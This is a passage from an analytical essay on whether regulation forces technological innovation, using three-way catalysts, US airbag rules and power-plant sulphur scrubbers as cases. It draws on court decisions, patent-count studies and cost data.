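The judgements about the three-way system are less certain than those about the oxidation catalyst. Dexter says that people had known for some years that rhodium could deal with nitrogen oxides, so the reaction was probably discovered before Johnson Matthey's 1971 patent. It is also unclear when Bosch began work on the sensor. If the company had designed it before 1970 for some other purpose, it would count as shelf technology. The new part seems to be the combination of a sensor, a controller and a fuel injector, which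 together kept the exhaust in the narrow band that the catalyst needed. Lee and colleagues likewise describe a shift in the industry's innovative effort from catalysts to electronics after 1975, and use patent counts to study it.

Japan, which kept a strict limit, offers a rough comparison with the United States. It adopted standards equivalent to the American ones in 1972, and its carmakers also said they could not meet them. The government delayed the nitrogen oxide limit but enforced it from 1978, at 0.25 grams per kilometre (0.4 grams per mile). *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006) reports that Japanese manufacturers put three-way systems on new models in June 1977, earlier than most of the industry had thought possible. Four years before, the National Academy of Sciences had called catalytic converters the "most disadvantageous" option for cost,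 fuel economy, maintenance and durability. In the United States, where Congress relaxed the limit, cars nationwide did not meet the original standards until 1994.

Zhu and colleagues present the Japanese companies as the pioneers, although Volvo was selling its system in California several months earlier. They mainly try to explain why the Japanese government held firm. They think Honda's engine was important because it undermined the claim that the standards were impossible to meet, even though it was not the eventual solution. They also point to stronger competition among Japan's nine carmakers and pressure from left-wing city governments. The comparison suggests that the strict limit for nitrogen oxides affected when the system arrived, although it isn't a clean experiment because Japanese firms could learn from American and European work.

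Closed-loop control also probably would not have appeared in this form without an emission limit. Electronic fuel injection was already coming into use, and the 1975 fuel-economy law gave carmakers another reason to control the mixture more precisely. But an engine designed only to save fuel would have run leaner, as Chrysler's did. The main reason to hold λ so close to 1 was to keep a three-way catalyst working, and drivers had little reason to pay for one.

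## Airbags: a working prototype that took two decades to become standard

In 1970, the year of the Clean Air Act, American carmakers also came under a technology-forcing safety rule. The Department of Transportation required new cars to have passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, such as fasten a belt. The department mainly had airbags in mind. Lee and colleagues describe the two rules as close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced both at once. Most new cars had catalytic converters within five years, but no American carmaker made airbags standard across its domestic range until Chrysler did in 1988.

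### What existed before the rule

The idea of the airbag was nearly twenty years old by 1970. In 1953 John Hetrick, an American engineer, and Walter Linderer, a German inventor, each received a patent for a cushion that would inflate in a car crash. Both designs used compressed air, which filled the cushion too slowly, and nobody yet had a sensor that could detect a crash quickly and reliably. Suppliers worked on both problems during the 1960s. Allen Breed, an American engineer, developed a sensor in which sudden deceleration threw a small ball forward, closing an electrical contact. The parts manufacturer Eaton worked on complete systems.

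In July 1969 the government's road-safety agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the following year, proposed requiring such systems. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the main early court case about the rule, the agency believed that airbags were "in the final stages of development" and wanted them in new cars by January 1972. Cane's summary of the case for law students, *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, reports that several carmakers and airbag developers were also confident the technology would soon be ready.

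"Final stages" was optimistic, since Ford first tried airbags in a fleet of cars in 1971 and General Motors in 1973. On the maturity scale used for the other cases, the airbag of 1969 was somewhere between a laboratory demonstration and a prototype tested in real conditions. It was less mature than the catalytic converter, which California had certified for use on cars in 1964. But the rule clearly did not cause the basic invention, and most of the remaining work was development.

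### A few hundredths of a second

An airbag has to recognise a crash and fill with gas before the person behind it hits the steering wheel or dashboard. A rough calculation shows how little time that leaves. Suppose a car hits a wall at v = 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour), and its front crumples by d = 0.6 metres while it slows at a steady rate. Then

deceleration a = v² ÷ 2d ≈ 150 m/s²

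time to stop = 2d ÷ v ≈ 0.09 seconds

An unbelted driver keeps moving at the original speed, and so moves forward relative to the car by ½at². A driver whose chest is 0.3 metres from the steering wheel reaches it after

t = √(2 × 0.3 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.06 seconds

If the sensor takes 0.02 seconds to detect the crash, the gas has about 0.04 seconds to fill the bag. Real cars don't slow down this evenly, but the estimate is roughly right. A driver sitting only 0.1 metres from the wheel, though, would reach it in less than 0.04 seconds and hit the bag while it was still bursting outwards.

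The sensor also must not trigger the airbag over potholes or parking bumps, because a bag that inflates at the wrong moment could cause a crash. In November 1970 the agency proposed that airbags not inflate in impacts below 15 miles per hour. After inflating, the bag has to deflate so that it absorbs the person's motion. The Sixth Circuit put the whole cycle at less than half a second.

Developers used either compressed gas or a chemical gas generator. Many later airbags burned sodium azide, a solid that breaks down very quickly into sodium and nitrogen:

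2NaN₃ → 2Na + 3N₂

This kind of chemistry came from the explosives industry, so carmakers had to rely on outside suppliers, as they did for catalysts. Reliability was a different problem, because an inspector can check a converter by measuring the exhaust, but an airbag may sit unused for ten years and then has to work the first time.

### The deadline keeps moving

The rule was an amendment to Standard 208, a federal safety standard that had originally required only seat belts. By the time of the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the government had issued about 60 notices on the subject. The main changes were:

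| Date | Decision | Deadline for passive restraints |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Agency proposes airbags | January 1972 |
| November 1970 | Agency issues the rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| March 1971 | Agency revises the rule | August 1973 |
| February 1972 | Agency allows seat belts with an ignition interlock for two years | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Department grants another year | August 1976 |
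| December 1976 | Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspends the requirement | None |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, issues a new rule | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all cars |
| April 1981 | Agency delays the rule for large cars | September 1982 |
| October 1981 | Agency rescinds the rule | None |
| 1984 | Agency reinstates it | 10% of 1987 models, rising to 100% of 1990 models |

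An ignition interlock stops a car from starting until the people in front have fastened their belts. Most carmakers chose this option for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned any safety standard that required or permitted interlocks, and gave itself the power to veto future standards that relied on anything other than seat belts.

At first, General Motors took airbags more seriously than its competitors did. It field-tested them in 1,000 Chevrolets in the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from Eaton, and offered airbags as an option on some Cadillacs, Oldsmobiles and Buicks from 1974. By 1976 it had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags. Lee and colleagues find this remarkably low, because a car with airbags did not need the unpopular interlock. General Motors then gave up on airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

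The low sales probably discouraged the government as well as the company. When Coleman suspended the requirement, he found that passive restraints were technologically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to win people over. Adams thought the demonstration was unnecessary and cancelled it within months of taking office.

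From 1976, the main obstacle was no longer building a working airbag. Gerard and Lave's explanation is that the safety agency was less credible than the EPA because it could postpone its own deadlines. This fits the history fairly well, since the agency or the department made every change in the table. A carmaker that spent heavily on airbags in 1973 because of the rule would have seen no return for more than a decade.

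### An unfinished test

The 1972 and 1977 versions of the rule were both performance standards, as the court noted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). They limited the injuries a crash dummy could suffer, mainly when a car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour.

The test dummy was less ready than the airbag. Carmakers complained that the dummy's specifications were so vague that different dummies gave different results, and in 1971 the agency admitted they were inadequate. As a temporary compromise, it offered to disregard a car's failure in an agency test if the car had passed the manufacturer's own properly conducted test and differences between dummies could explain the failure.

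The carmakers challenged the rule in *Chrysler Corp v Department of Transportation*. In December 1972, the Sixth Circuit held that substantial evidence supported the decision to require passive restraints, but that the test dummy was not objective, as the law required of safety standards. One judge partly dissented, and thought the agency could make the industry develop the test equipment along with the safety device. The court repeated its finding about the dummy in a later case that Ford brought.

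The majority's position seems more workable, because a company that designs both the product and the test has a reason to choose an easy test. Still, the ruling shows that a performance standard can fail even when the technology works, if the government cannot reliably measure the result.

### Automatic belts and *State Farm*

In the 1972 case, the carmakers all argued that the rule in effect required airbags, because nothing else could meet the injury limits. The court found nothing in the record to contradict them. But another kind of passive restraint existed, the automatic seat belt, which is attached to the car door and closes around the occupant when the door shuts.

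In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year, assuming that carmakers would meet the new rule by putting airbags in 60% of cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. In 1980 it still expected to save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had automatic protection. By 1981, however, carmakers were planning to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. This shows that carmakers found a cheaper way to comply once they had to, but it doesn't prove that their earlier argument was wrong at the time, because the government had revised the rule since 1972.

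As the calculation in the first section would predict, the carmakers chose the cheap existing method, even though these belts might protect hardly anyone.

NHTSA, by then under the Reagan administration, concluded that the rule might bring few safety benefits at a cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it. Insurance companies sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the rescission was "arbitrary and capricious" because the agency had not adequately explained it. The Court told NHTSA to consider the matter further, keep the rule, or amend it in a way that its own analysis supported, but did not order the government to require airbags.

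The decision probably made the rule more credible, since NHTSA now needed better reasons to abandon it than those it had given in 1981. The agency reinstated the requirement in 1984. A Department of Justice brief describes a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986. Carmakers could still use automatic belts, but the agency offered extra credit for airbags.

### Did the rule or the market bring airbags back?

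Chrysler made airbags standard in its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. The policy scholar John Graham argued in *Auto Safety* (1989) that the market mostly drove these decisions. As Lee and colleagues summarise his view, carmakers had begun to treat safety as part of customer satisfaction and believed buyers would now pay more for it.

The dates count against a purely commercial explanation. Chrysler and Ford acted in the middle of the phase-in, when they had to put passive restraints in a growing share of their cars. Automatic belts would also have complied, so the law did not force them to choose airbags. It seems likely that the rule made them install some passive restraint and that demand helped persuade them to choose airbags. Demand alone had not been enough in the 1970s, when General Motors sold so few airbags.

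In 1991, Congress passed a law that specifically required airbags. Cars built from September 1997 and light trucks built from September 1998 had to have them for both the driver and the front passenger, as well as ordinary seat belts. By then airbags were already in wide use, so the law was closer to technology following than to technology forcing.

### What the prototypes had not shown

NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the dead were children, including babies in rear-facing seats, and others were small adults who sat close to the steering wheel. Most of the victims were not wearing a seat belt or were wearing it improperly. NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, but a different design could have prevented most of the deaths they caused.

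The official test had encouraged the dangerous design. It used a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall, about the size of an average man, and required a passive restraint to protect him without a belt. An airbag must inflate with great force to stop an unbelted man at 30 miles per hour. A child leaning on the dashboard is as close to the airbag as the driver 0.1 metres from the wheel in the earlier calculation, and takes that force directly.

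Engineers had some awareness of the danger. Lee and colleagues mention controversy in the 1970s about "out-of-position" occupants, who were too close to the bag or not sitting upright. But the trials were too small to show how often airbags would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of General Motors' 10,000 cars had a crash that set off an airbag, and that one in 10,000 of those airbags killed someone who would otherwise have lived. That gives 300 inflations and an expected 0.03 deaths, so the trial would have a 97% chance of seeing none. With ten million cars, the same rates would give 30 deaths.

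In 1997 NHTSA changed its test to let carmakers use less forceful airbags. Nearly 90% of the airbag deaths it counted were in vehicles built before 1998. In 1998 Congress required "advanced" airbags that would protect people of all sizes and reduce the danger to children, and the requirement was phased in from the early 2000s. The later tests included dummies of small women and children, and manufacturers added sensors that could turn off an airbag or inflate it more gently depending on who was in the seat. Much of the engineering that made airbags safe for everyone therefore came after they were standard.

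### Counting the patents

Lee and colleagues compared the two rules by counting patents. They searched American patents by technical class and keyword, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, which left 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the devices that carmakers installed to comply.

They related the two with a negative binomial model, which statisticians use for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In simplified form:

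expected patents in year t = exp(β₀ + β₁ log(compliance cost in year t − 1) + β₂ (all car patents in year t) + year effect)

The term for all car patents is there to separate safety or emissions work from a general rise in patenting. The year effect picks up anything else that was unusual about a given year. The coefficient β₁ shows how patenting changed with compliance cost in the year before:

| Type of patent | Number | β₁ | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
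|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety | 6,357 | 0.356 | 0.123 | Yes |
| Airbags | 2,342 | 0.907 | 0.227 | Yes |
| Seat belts | 1,483 | 0.386 | 0.281 | No |
| All emission control | 2,108 | −0.085 | 0.088 | No |
| Catalysts | 635 | 0.004 | 0.109 | No |
| Electronic control | 574 | 0.013 | 0.345 | No |

For airbags, a 10% rise in compliance cost was associated with about 9% more patents the next year. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation stimulated airbag innovation but had little effect on seat belt innovation.

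The result for emissions is odd, since most historians regard the Clean Air Act as the more successful rule. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the 1980s, when the government did not tighten emission limits. They argue that a single coefficient averages over the whole period and so hides the effect of regulation in the 1970s and 1990s. Their year effects for emission patents are mostly large and positive in those two decades, with peaks in 1976 and 1993. They also say that the effects tend to peak one to three years before a new limit applied, as expected if companies were preparing for it.

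### Problems with the comparison

The explanation is reasonable as history, but it doesn't account well for the statistics. Compliance cost and total car patents are the same for every company in a given year. If the model gives a year its own effect, that year cannot help to estimate the other coefficients. In the main emissions regression, only 1970, 1983 and 1998 have no effect of their own, so the estimate of −0.085 rests on those three years and is not an average over three decades. The safety results also depend on a handful of years, so the contrast between airbags and emission controls is much weaker than it appears in the table.

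The timing is also a problem. Lee and colleagues use the previous year's cost because companies do research before a standard takes effect, but patents should therefore come before the cost, not after. The cost of emission controls rose steeply between 1980 and 1984, when carmakers were installing three-way catalysts they had developed in the 1970s, and by then patenting had fallen.

The difference between airbags and seat belts is also uncertain. The seat-belt estimate is positive but imprecise, and the gap between the two estimates is not statistically significant if they are treated as independent. The year effects suggest that regulation did influence work on belts. For airbags, they are positive from 1971 to 1973, when the rule first looked serious, and negative from 1974 to 1989. For seat belts, they are high in 1973 and 1974, the years of the interlock, and again in 1979 and 1980,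 when carmakers were preparing to fit automatic belts. These effects depend partly on the same fragile coefficients, but the pattern makes sense if engineers worked on the method their companies planned to use.

Lee and colleagues present the airbag result as evidence against Graham's view, and note that he relied on interviews while they used patents. However, their measure of compliance cost includes the cost of airbags, so it rose when carmakers installed more of them in the 1990s, whether they were responding to the law or to their customers. Suppliers would have had reason to patent improvements either way, so the correlation doesn't show whether regulation or customer demand led to the patents.

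### What patent counts leave out

A count gives every patent the same weight, even though the two 1953 patents contained the basic idea of the airbag and nearly all of the 2,342 airbag patents in the study came later. Some of the later ones may have solved essential problems with the sensor or the gas generator, while others probably covered details such as a new way to fold the bag.

Patent counts also depend on what researchers include. The safety keywords covered tyres, windows and theft as well as airbags and belts, which is partly why there were three times as many safety patents as emission patents. A large count does not mean that a technology reached the public. In 1983 carmakers were still selling almost no airbags, despite the surge in patents a decade before.

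The patent study mainly shows when engineers were busy, which is limited but useful evidence on whether regulation induced invention. Airbag patents surged in the early 1970s, just after the government announced its plans, which suggests that the rule did speed up development. The surge faded quickly when the deadline began to slip.

### Later work on emissions and suppliers

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) returned to emissions with a better model. It used 2,098 patents from 1970 to 1998, replaced most of the separate year effects with seven longer periods, and let the effect of compliance cost differ between periods. This time, compliance cost was significantly related to patenting in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two strictest laws, and the effect was larger in the first period. The effect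 held for both carmakers and their suppliers.

This partly supports their earlier explanation. They assumed that the cost of the devices stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, and again from 1984 until new limits took effect in 1994. With cost nearly constant in both of the important periods, the model can't really show that patenting rose with cost. It comes closer to showing that companies patented more when they faced demanding new limits. The raw counts also suggest this, since emission patents rose in the early 1970s, stayed below 50 a year for most of the 1980s, and rose again from the end of that decade.

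In 2011 Lee, Veloso and Hounshell published a revised version in a journal as *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*. They again found that both carmakers and suppliers innovated under the emission standards. American companies became more innovative than foreign ones selling in the United States, but only in the early years of regulation.

A more recent working paper, *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers* (Gessner, 2026), examines whether the European Union's carbon dioxide limits on carmakers also changed what their suppliers invented. The limits capped average emissions across the new cars each manufacturer sold at 130 grams per kilometre in 2015 and 95 in 2020.

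He could not simply compare suppliers of carmakers that found the limit hard to meet with suppliers of those that found it easy, because a carmaker already moving to electric cars would both emit less and choose different suppliers. So he used the 2015 scandal in which American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel pollution tests. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol cars on average, and many carmakers relied on them to meet the limit. After the scandal, diesel's share of the market fell from more than 50% in 2014 to 34% in 2019. Carmakers that had depended on diesel then found the limit harder to meet, for reasons that had little to do with their suppliers' research.

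Gessner found that when the limit became one percentage point stricter for a supplier's customers, the supplier applied for 12.6% more patents on low- or zero-emission technology the following year, or about 1.5 extra patents for the average supplier. This evidence is much more convincing than a comparison of yearly totals, because Gessner compared companies that faced different amounts of pressure at the same time.

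The increase came from suppliers that already had expertise in the field, and carmakers under more pressure became more likely to buy from companies that had already patented relevant technology. Regulation therefore led to new patents, but seems to have done so largely by giving more business to companies that already knew how to do the work. Breed and Eaton were in a similar position in 1970, except that their customers could still expect the deadline to be postponed.

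## Sulphur scrubbers: a rule based on what was "adequately demonstrated"

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress gave the EPA less freedom over power stations than it had given itself over cars. For new plants, the agency could set only limits that were achievable with a method it considered "adequately demonstrated". In December 1971 it limited sulphur dioxide emissions from new coal-fired power stations. The gas irritates the eyes, nose and throat, and is a main cause of acid rain.

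For plants burning high-sulphur coal, the obvious way to comply was to install a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur dioxide out of the smoke. In 1971, American power stations operated three commercial scrubbers. The case is therefore a good test of what a rule can do for a method that has been shown to work somewhere but is rarely used.

### How a wet limestone scrubber works

When coal burns, the sulphur in it combines with oxygen to form sulphur dioxide. In a wet limestone scrubber, this flue gas passes through a tower where nozzles spray it with a slurry of powdered limestone and water. The sulphur dioxide dissolves in the droplets, forms an acid and reacts with the limestone (calcium carbonate). In simplified form:

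SO₂ + CaCO₃ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

The slurry carries the calcium sulphite down to a tank at the bottom. In most modern scrubbers, operators blow air through the tank to turn the sulphite into gypsum, which manufacturers can use in wallboard:

2CaSO₃ + O₂ + 4H₂O → 2(CaSO₄·2H₂O)

Pumps then return most of the slurry to the nozzles. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, report that this version reliably removes at least 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Wet limestone systems of all kinds made up about 72% of the world's scrubbing capacity at the time.

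The chemistry is simple, but the quantities are large. By a rough calculation, a 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur uses about 200 tonnes of coal an hour and produces 14 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. To remove 90% of that, the scrubber needs about 20 tonnes of limestone an hour and makes about 34 tonnes of gypsum. If a small part of the gypsum hardens on the nozzles and walls, it can soon block the tower.

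### What existed before the rule

The basic method was decades old. Three London power stations, Battersea, Fulham and Bankside, washed sulphur dioxide out of their flue gas long before American plants did. Taylor and colleagues date the first British scrubbers to 1926, but that is probably a few years too early, because Battersea did not start generating until the 1930s.

American utilities mostly preferred cheaper methods. They built tall chimneys to spread the gas over a wider area, adjusted their operations when the weather was likely to trap it, or bought coal with less sulphur. Federal agencies did some research on scrubbing. Before 1955 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, tested a scrubber that used an ammonia solution. In 1957 other agencies began to study dry materials that could absorb the gas, and in 1969 the TVA took part in a full-scale trial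 that injected dry limestone. Major work on a commercial scrubber at an American plant did not begin until 1965.

On the four-step maturity scale, the scrubber had been a product in use in London, but in the United States it had barely passed the third step, a prototype tested in real conditions.

The 1971 rule did not require anyone to buy one. It was a performance standard of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from the fuel. If a coal would emit E pounds without any controls, the plant had to remove

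1 − 1.2 ÷ E

of its sulphur dioxide. The 3.5% sulphur coal in the calculation above would emit about 6.5 pounds, so the plant would have to remove about 82%. Coal with 0.6% sulphur and the same heat content would emit about 1.1 pounds and need no treatment at all. Congress and the EPA later changed the rules in ways that made scrubbers first harder and then easier to avoid:

| Rule | Requirement | Ways to comply |
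|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | At most 1.2 pounds per million Btu from new plants | Low-sulphur coal, cleaned coal or a scrubber |
| 1979 standard, under a 1977 law | New plants must also remove 70–90% of their sulphur dioxide | In practice, a scrubber |
| 1990 law | A national cap on emissions, with tradable permits from 1995 | Any method, including buying permits |

### What counts as "adequately demonstrated"

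The utilities challenged the 1971 standard, arguing that scrubbers were not proven enough to support it. Section 111 of the Act required a standard to reflect the emission limit "achievable through the application of the best system of emission reduction" that the head of the EPA, taking cost into account, determined to be adequately demonstrated. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington, which had already decided the carmakers' case, interpreted these words in two further cases.

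The first was the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), about dust from new cement plants. The EPA had relied mainly on tests at existing plants. Judge Leventhal, as he had with cars, allowed reasonable projections from existing technology but not "crystal ball" inquiry. The manufacturers also wanted the EPA to quantify the benefits of cleaner air and weigh them against the costs. The court refused to require this because the Act set tight deadlines and the benefits were hard, perhaps impossible, to quantify. It found it sufficient that the EPA had considered the cost, which the agency put at about 12% of the investment in a new plant.

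The EPA still had to reconsider parts of the standard. One part limited how opaque the smoke could be, which trained inspectors judged by eye, and the court doubted that this was objective enough. The airbag regulators had a similar problem with their crash dummy.

Sulphuric acid manufacturers and power companies brought the second case, *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in the D.C. Circuit. The court applied separate tests to the system and the emission limit. The system must be adequately demonstrated, meaning that it is reasonably reliable and reasonably efficient, without exorbitant expense or environmental harm. The limit only has to be achievable with that system. The limit cannot be purely theoretical or experimental, but the industry need not already meet it routinely.

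The acid plants show how little evidence could be enough for a method to count as "adequately demonstrated". The EPA based its limit for most of them on dual absorption, which turns leftover sulphur dioxide into acid in a second pass. European manufacturers used the process widely, but only one American plant did when the EPA ran its tests. The agency set a limit of 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid, while most of the companies that commented wanted 6.5.

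The EPA's own tests had found emissions below 2.0 pounds, but the court gave them little weight because the plant was running at about half its capacity. It relied on 19 readings that the plant's owner had taken near full capacity. These averaged about 4.6 pounds, and only three met the limit. The court upheld the limit anyway, noting that Congress wanted new plants to control pollution to the "maximum practicable degree". However, it told the EPA to reconsider its failure to allow for start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns, since the evidence did not show that plants could meet the standards at those times. The power companies won the same reconsideration, but the court found that the EPA had acted properly on most of the standards in the case.

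Section 111 is therefore somewhere between technology forcing and technology following. The agency could demand a better result than most plants were achieving, but it had to start from a system that already worked. The law was stricter for existing plants in one respect. As Johnson recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that a state could impose limits that no feasible technology could meet, if it needed them to achieve national air quality standards.

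The phrase "adequately demonstrated" later became central to a dispute over carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from flue gas for underground storage. In spring 2024 the EPA set limits based on 90% capture for coal plants that would run beyond 2038 and for heavily used new gas plants, with compliance from 2032. It relied partly on Boundary Dam, a coal-fired unit in Saskatchewan that had been capturing carbon dioxide since 2014. Opponents replied that Boundary Dam had not sustained 90% over long periods. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA proposed to repeal the limits, arguing in part that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated.

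Both sides could cite *Essex*, which requires a system to be reasonably reliable but does not require the industry to be meeting the limit already. Scrubbers in 1971 may have been no better proven than carbon capture in 2024. But a utility that distrusted scrubbers could switch to low-sulphur coal, while no low-carbon coal exists for one that distrusts carbon capture.

### Scrubbers that needed dynamite

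The utilities' doubts about scrubbers had some basis. In the early units, solids came out of the slurry, formed a hard scale on the equipment and plugged pipes and nozzles. Some units ran for only a few days before workers had to clear them with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. The acidic slurry also caused severe corrosion. One expert told Taylor and colleagues about a utility that regularly took part of its scrubber out of service and repaired it within 24 hours, using about 40 people on a shift to replace nozzles, fan blades and other parts.

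The government paid for much of the work on these problems. In 1972 the EPA funded three 10-megawatt prototypes at the TVA's Shawnee power station in Kentucky, where engineers could test scrubbers on real flue gas without risking a whole plant. Taylor and colleagues call this facility key to the development of the scrubbers now used around the world. The EPA also ran a much smaller pilot plant, and in 1973 it began sponsoring the SO2 Symposium, a regular conference where utilities, equipment makers and researchers compared results.

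The EPA's spending on sulphur control peaked in the 1975 fiscal year. A 1980 report quoted by Taylor and colleagues attributes the increase to "continued utility resistance to scrubbers" and doubts about whether the standard would survive repeated lawsuits. So the EPA was paying to show that scrubbers worked several years after it had used them to justify a standard.

Scale forms when the slurry holds more dissolved gypsum than it can keep in solution. Engineers learned to control this, for example by keeping plenty of gypsum crystals in the slurry so that new gypsum would grow on them instead of on the walls. Utilities also changed who ran the scrubbers. In the late 1970s, boiler workers supervised by a mechanical engineer typically looked after the scrubber as well as the boiler. By the 1980s, many utilities had hired chemical engineers or trained some operators in scrubber chemistry and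 made running the scrubber a separate job.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of this experience with a learning curve, which relates cost to the total amount of work that an industry has done. They used records from 88 American power plants that had run wet limestone scrubbers for at least 12 years without a break. Each time the total amount of electricity generated with these scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising them fell to 83% of its previous level:

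cost after n doublings = initial cost × 0.83ⁿ

After three doublings, an eightfold increase in experience, the cost would be about 57% of the original. Taylor and colleagues left out plants with shorter records, which may have excluded some of the worst scrubbers, so the true improvement could have been smaller. The rate of improvement is similar to those in many industries where the government has a much smaller role. Regulation gave operators scrubbers to learn on, but it did not make them learn unusually fast.

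New scrubbers improved too. The estimated capital cost of a standard system, which removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide at a 500-megawatt plant, fell by half over about 20 years. These estimates come from five engineering cost studies, not from what utilities paid. By 1989 the best wet scrubbers removed 95%. Reliability had also stopped being a serious problem. A study of 111 installations between 1986 and 1988 found that in 70% of them, the scrubber accounted for 1% or less of the time the plant was unavailable.

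### Regulation or research money?

Taylor and colleagues asked whether government had done more for invention by creating a market for scrubbers or by paying for research. They used American patents, public research budgets, papers from the SO2 Symposium, cost and performance records, and interviews with experts. The project grew out of Taylor's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities* (2001). For the dissertation, Taylor interviewed experts at a 1999 industry conference and kept their names confidential.

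They built two collections of patents. For the first, they asked the main patent examiner for sulphur dioxide controls how he searched for earlier inventions, and searched the same patent classes. This gave 2,681 patents issued between 1887 and 1997. For the second, they searched the titles and abstracts of patents granted between 1975 and 1996 and removed the irrelevant ones, which left 1,237. These came from 408 classes, so a search by class alone could easily miss some. They also checked both collections against lists from leading scrubber manufacturers.

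Inventors applied for at most four of the patents in the first collection in any year before the late 1960s, and for at least 76 in every year after 1970. The number began to rise in 1967, when drafts of a new air quality law included national standards, and a year before a large increase in federal research funding. The highest counts came in 1978 and 1979, close to the 1977 law and the 1979 standard, and in 1988 and 1992, the latter close to the 1990 law. No new law explains the 1988 peak, but the experts said that inventors were expecting one because Congress had seriously tried to tighten the Act in 1987.

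Taylor and colleagues then tested the relationship with a simple regression. They represented each law or standard by a variable switched on for the years when inventors were likely to be responding to it. These variables explained 39% of the yearly variation in the first collection of patents and 64% in the second. Public research spending explained only 4% in the first and a negligible amount in the second.

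This comparison exaggerates the difference. A model with several on-off variables and only about two decades of data in the second collection can fit the peaks fairly well, especially when researchers choose the years in which each variable applies, whereas the research spending model had only one series. The history before 1970 is more persuasive, because the federal government had funded research on air pollution since 1955 and yet hardly anyone had patented anything. The same pattern seems to hold for nitrogen oxides. Hounshell and his co-authors reviewed controls at power plants and found that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States began only after strict rules were in place.

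Public research money may still have mattered a great deal for making scrubbers work. An engineer at Shawnee who learned how to prevent scale could have published the result or explained it at the symposium without patenting it. The experts considered the symposium essential, particularly the informal conversations after the sessions. The spending data also leave out the TVA's own money and all private research. The EPA raised its budget partly to defend the 1971 standard, so the spending was partly an effect of regulation. Taylor and colleagues recommend combining regulation with research funding, and argue against a policy of funding research and waiting for the technology to mature.

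The rules affected what people invented as well as how much. Until 1979, utilities could often comply by using coal cleaned before burning, and patents on coal cleaning grew quickly. The cleaning methods on sale removed less than 30% of the sulphur, so they could not meet the 1979 standard by themselves. Coal-cleaning patents then fell sharply, and engineers worked more on dry scrubbers, which suited low-sulphur coal. Researchers from different kinds of organisation also began to co-write more conference papers, although growing concern about acid rain may have contributed as much as the rules did.

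The 1979 standard applied only to new or substantially modified plants, so it also gave utilities a reason to keep old ones running, and they bought fewer scrubbers than the manufacturers had expected.

### Cheaper scrubbers or cleaner air?

A patent count does not show whether an invention made scrubbers cheaper or made them remove more pollution. Popp (2001) tried to separate the two in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, and published a revised version of the paper in 2003. He thought the 1990 law had changed plants' incentives. Under the 1979 standard, a plant gained nothing from removing more than the required share of its sulphur dioxide, but it did gain from removing that share more cheaply. Under the trading programme that followed, a plant that removed more could sell its spare permits or buy fewer.

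Popp matched patents with data on 180 scrubbers. He assumed that a patent takes time to influence the industry and then slowly becomes obsolete, so the stock of knowledge in year t was

Kₜ = Σ e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) × (patents granted in year t − s)

where s is the number of years since the grant. The first term represents obsolescence and the second represents the spread of the idea. With these rates, a patent has its greatest influence after four years. He then compared this stock with the performance and running costs of scrubbers, allowing for other differences between plants.

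Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect on sulphur removal. Four years after its grant, a patent from the 1990s raised a new scrubber's removal rate by 0.024 percentage points, about 80 times as much as an earlier one. Inventors obtained about 66 of these later patents a year, and a year's patents together added 1.6 points. Patents from both periods reduced running costs, which averaged $3.05 million. After four years, a patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's costs by about $4,100 a year on average, and a later one by about $6,400.

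The scrubbers utilities bought fit Popp's account of the incentives. Of those installed under the 1979 standard, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Of the 26 he classed as products of the 1990 law, 73% removed at least 95%.

But engineers may not have had to invent the better scrubbers in the 1990s. Taylor and colleagues found that most of the improvement in sulphur removal came before the 1990 law, and the best systems had reached 95% by 1989. A utility with no reason to exceed 90% would not have bought one of these systems, so the average scrubber could lag well behind the best.

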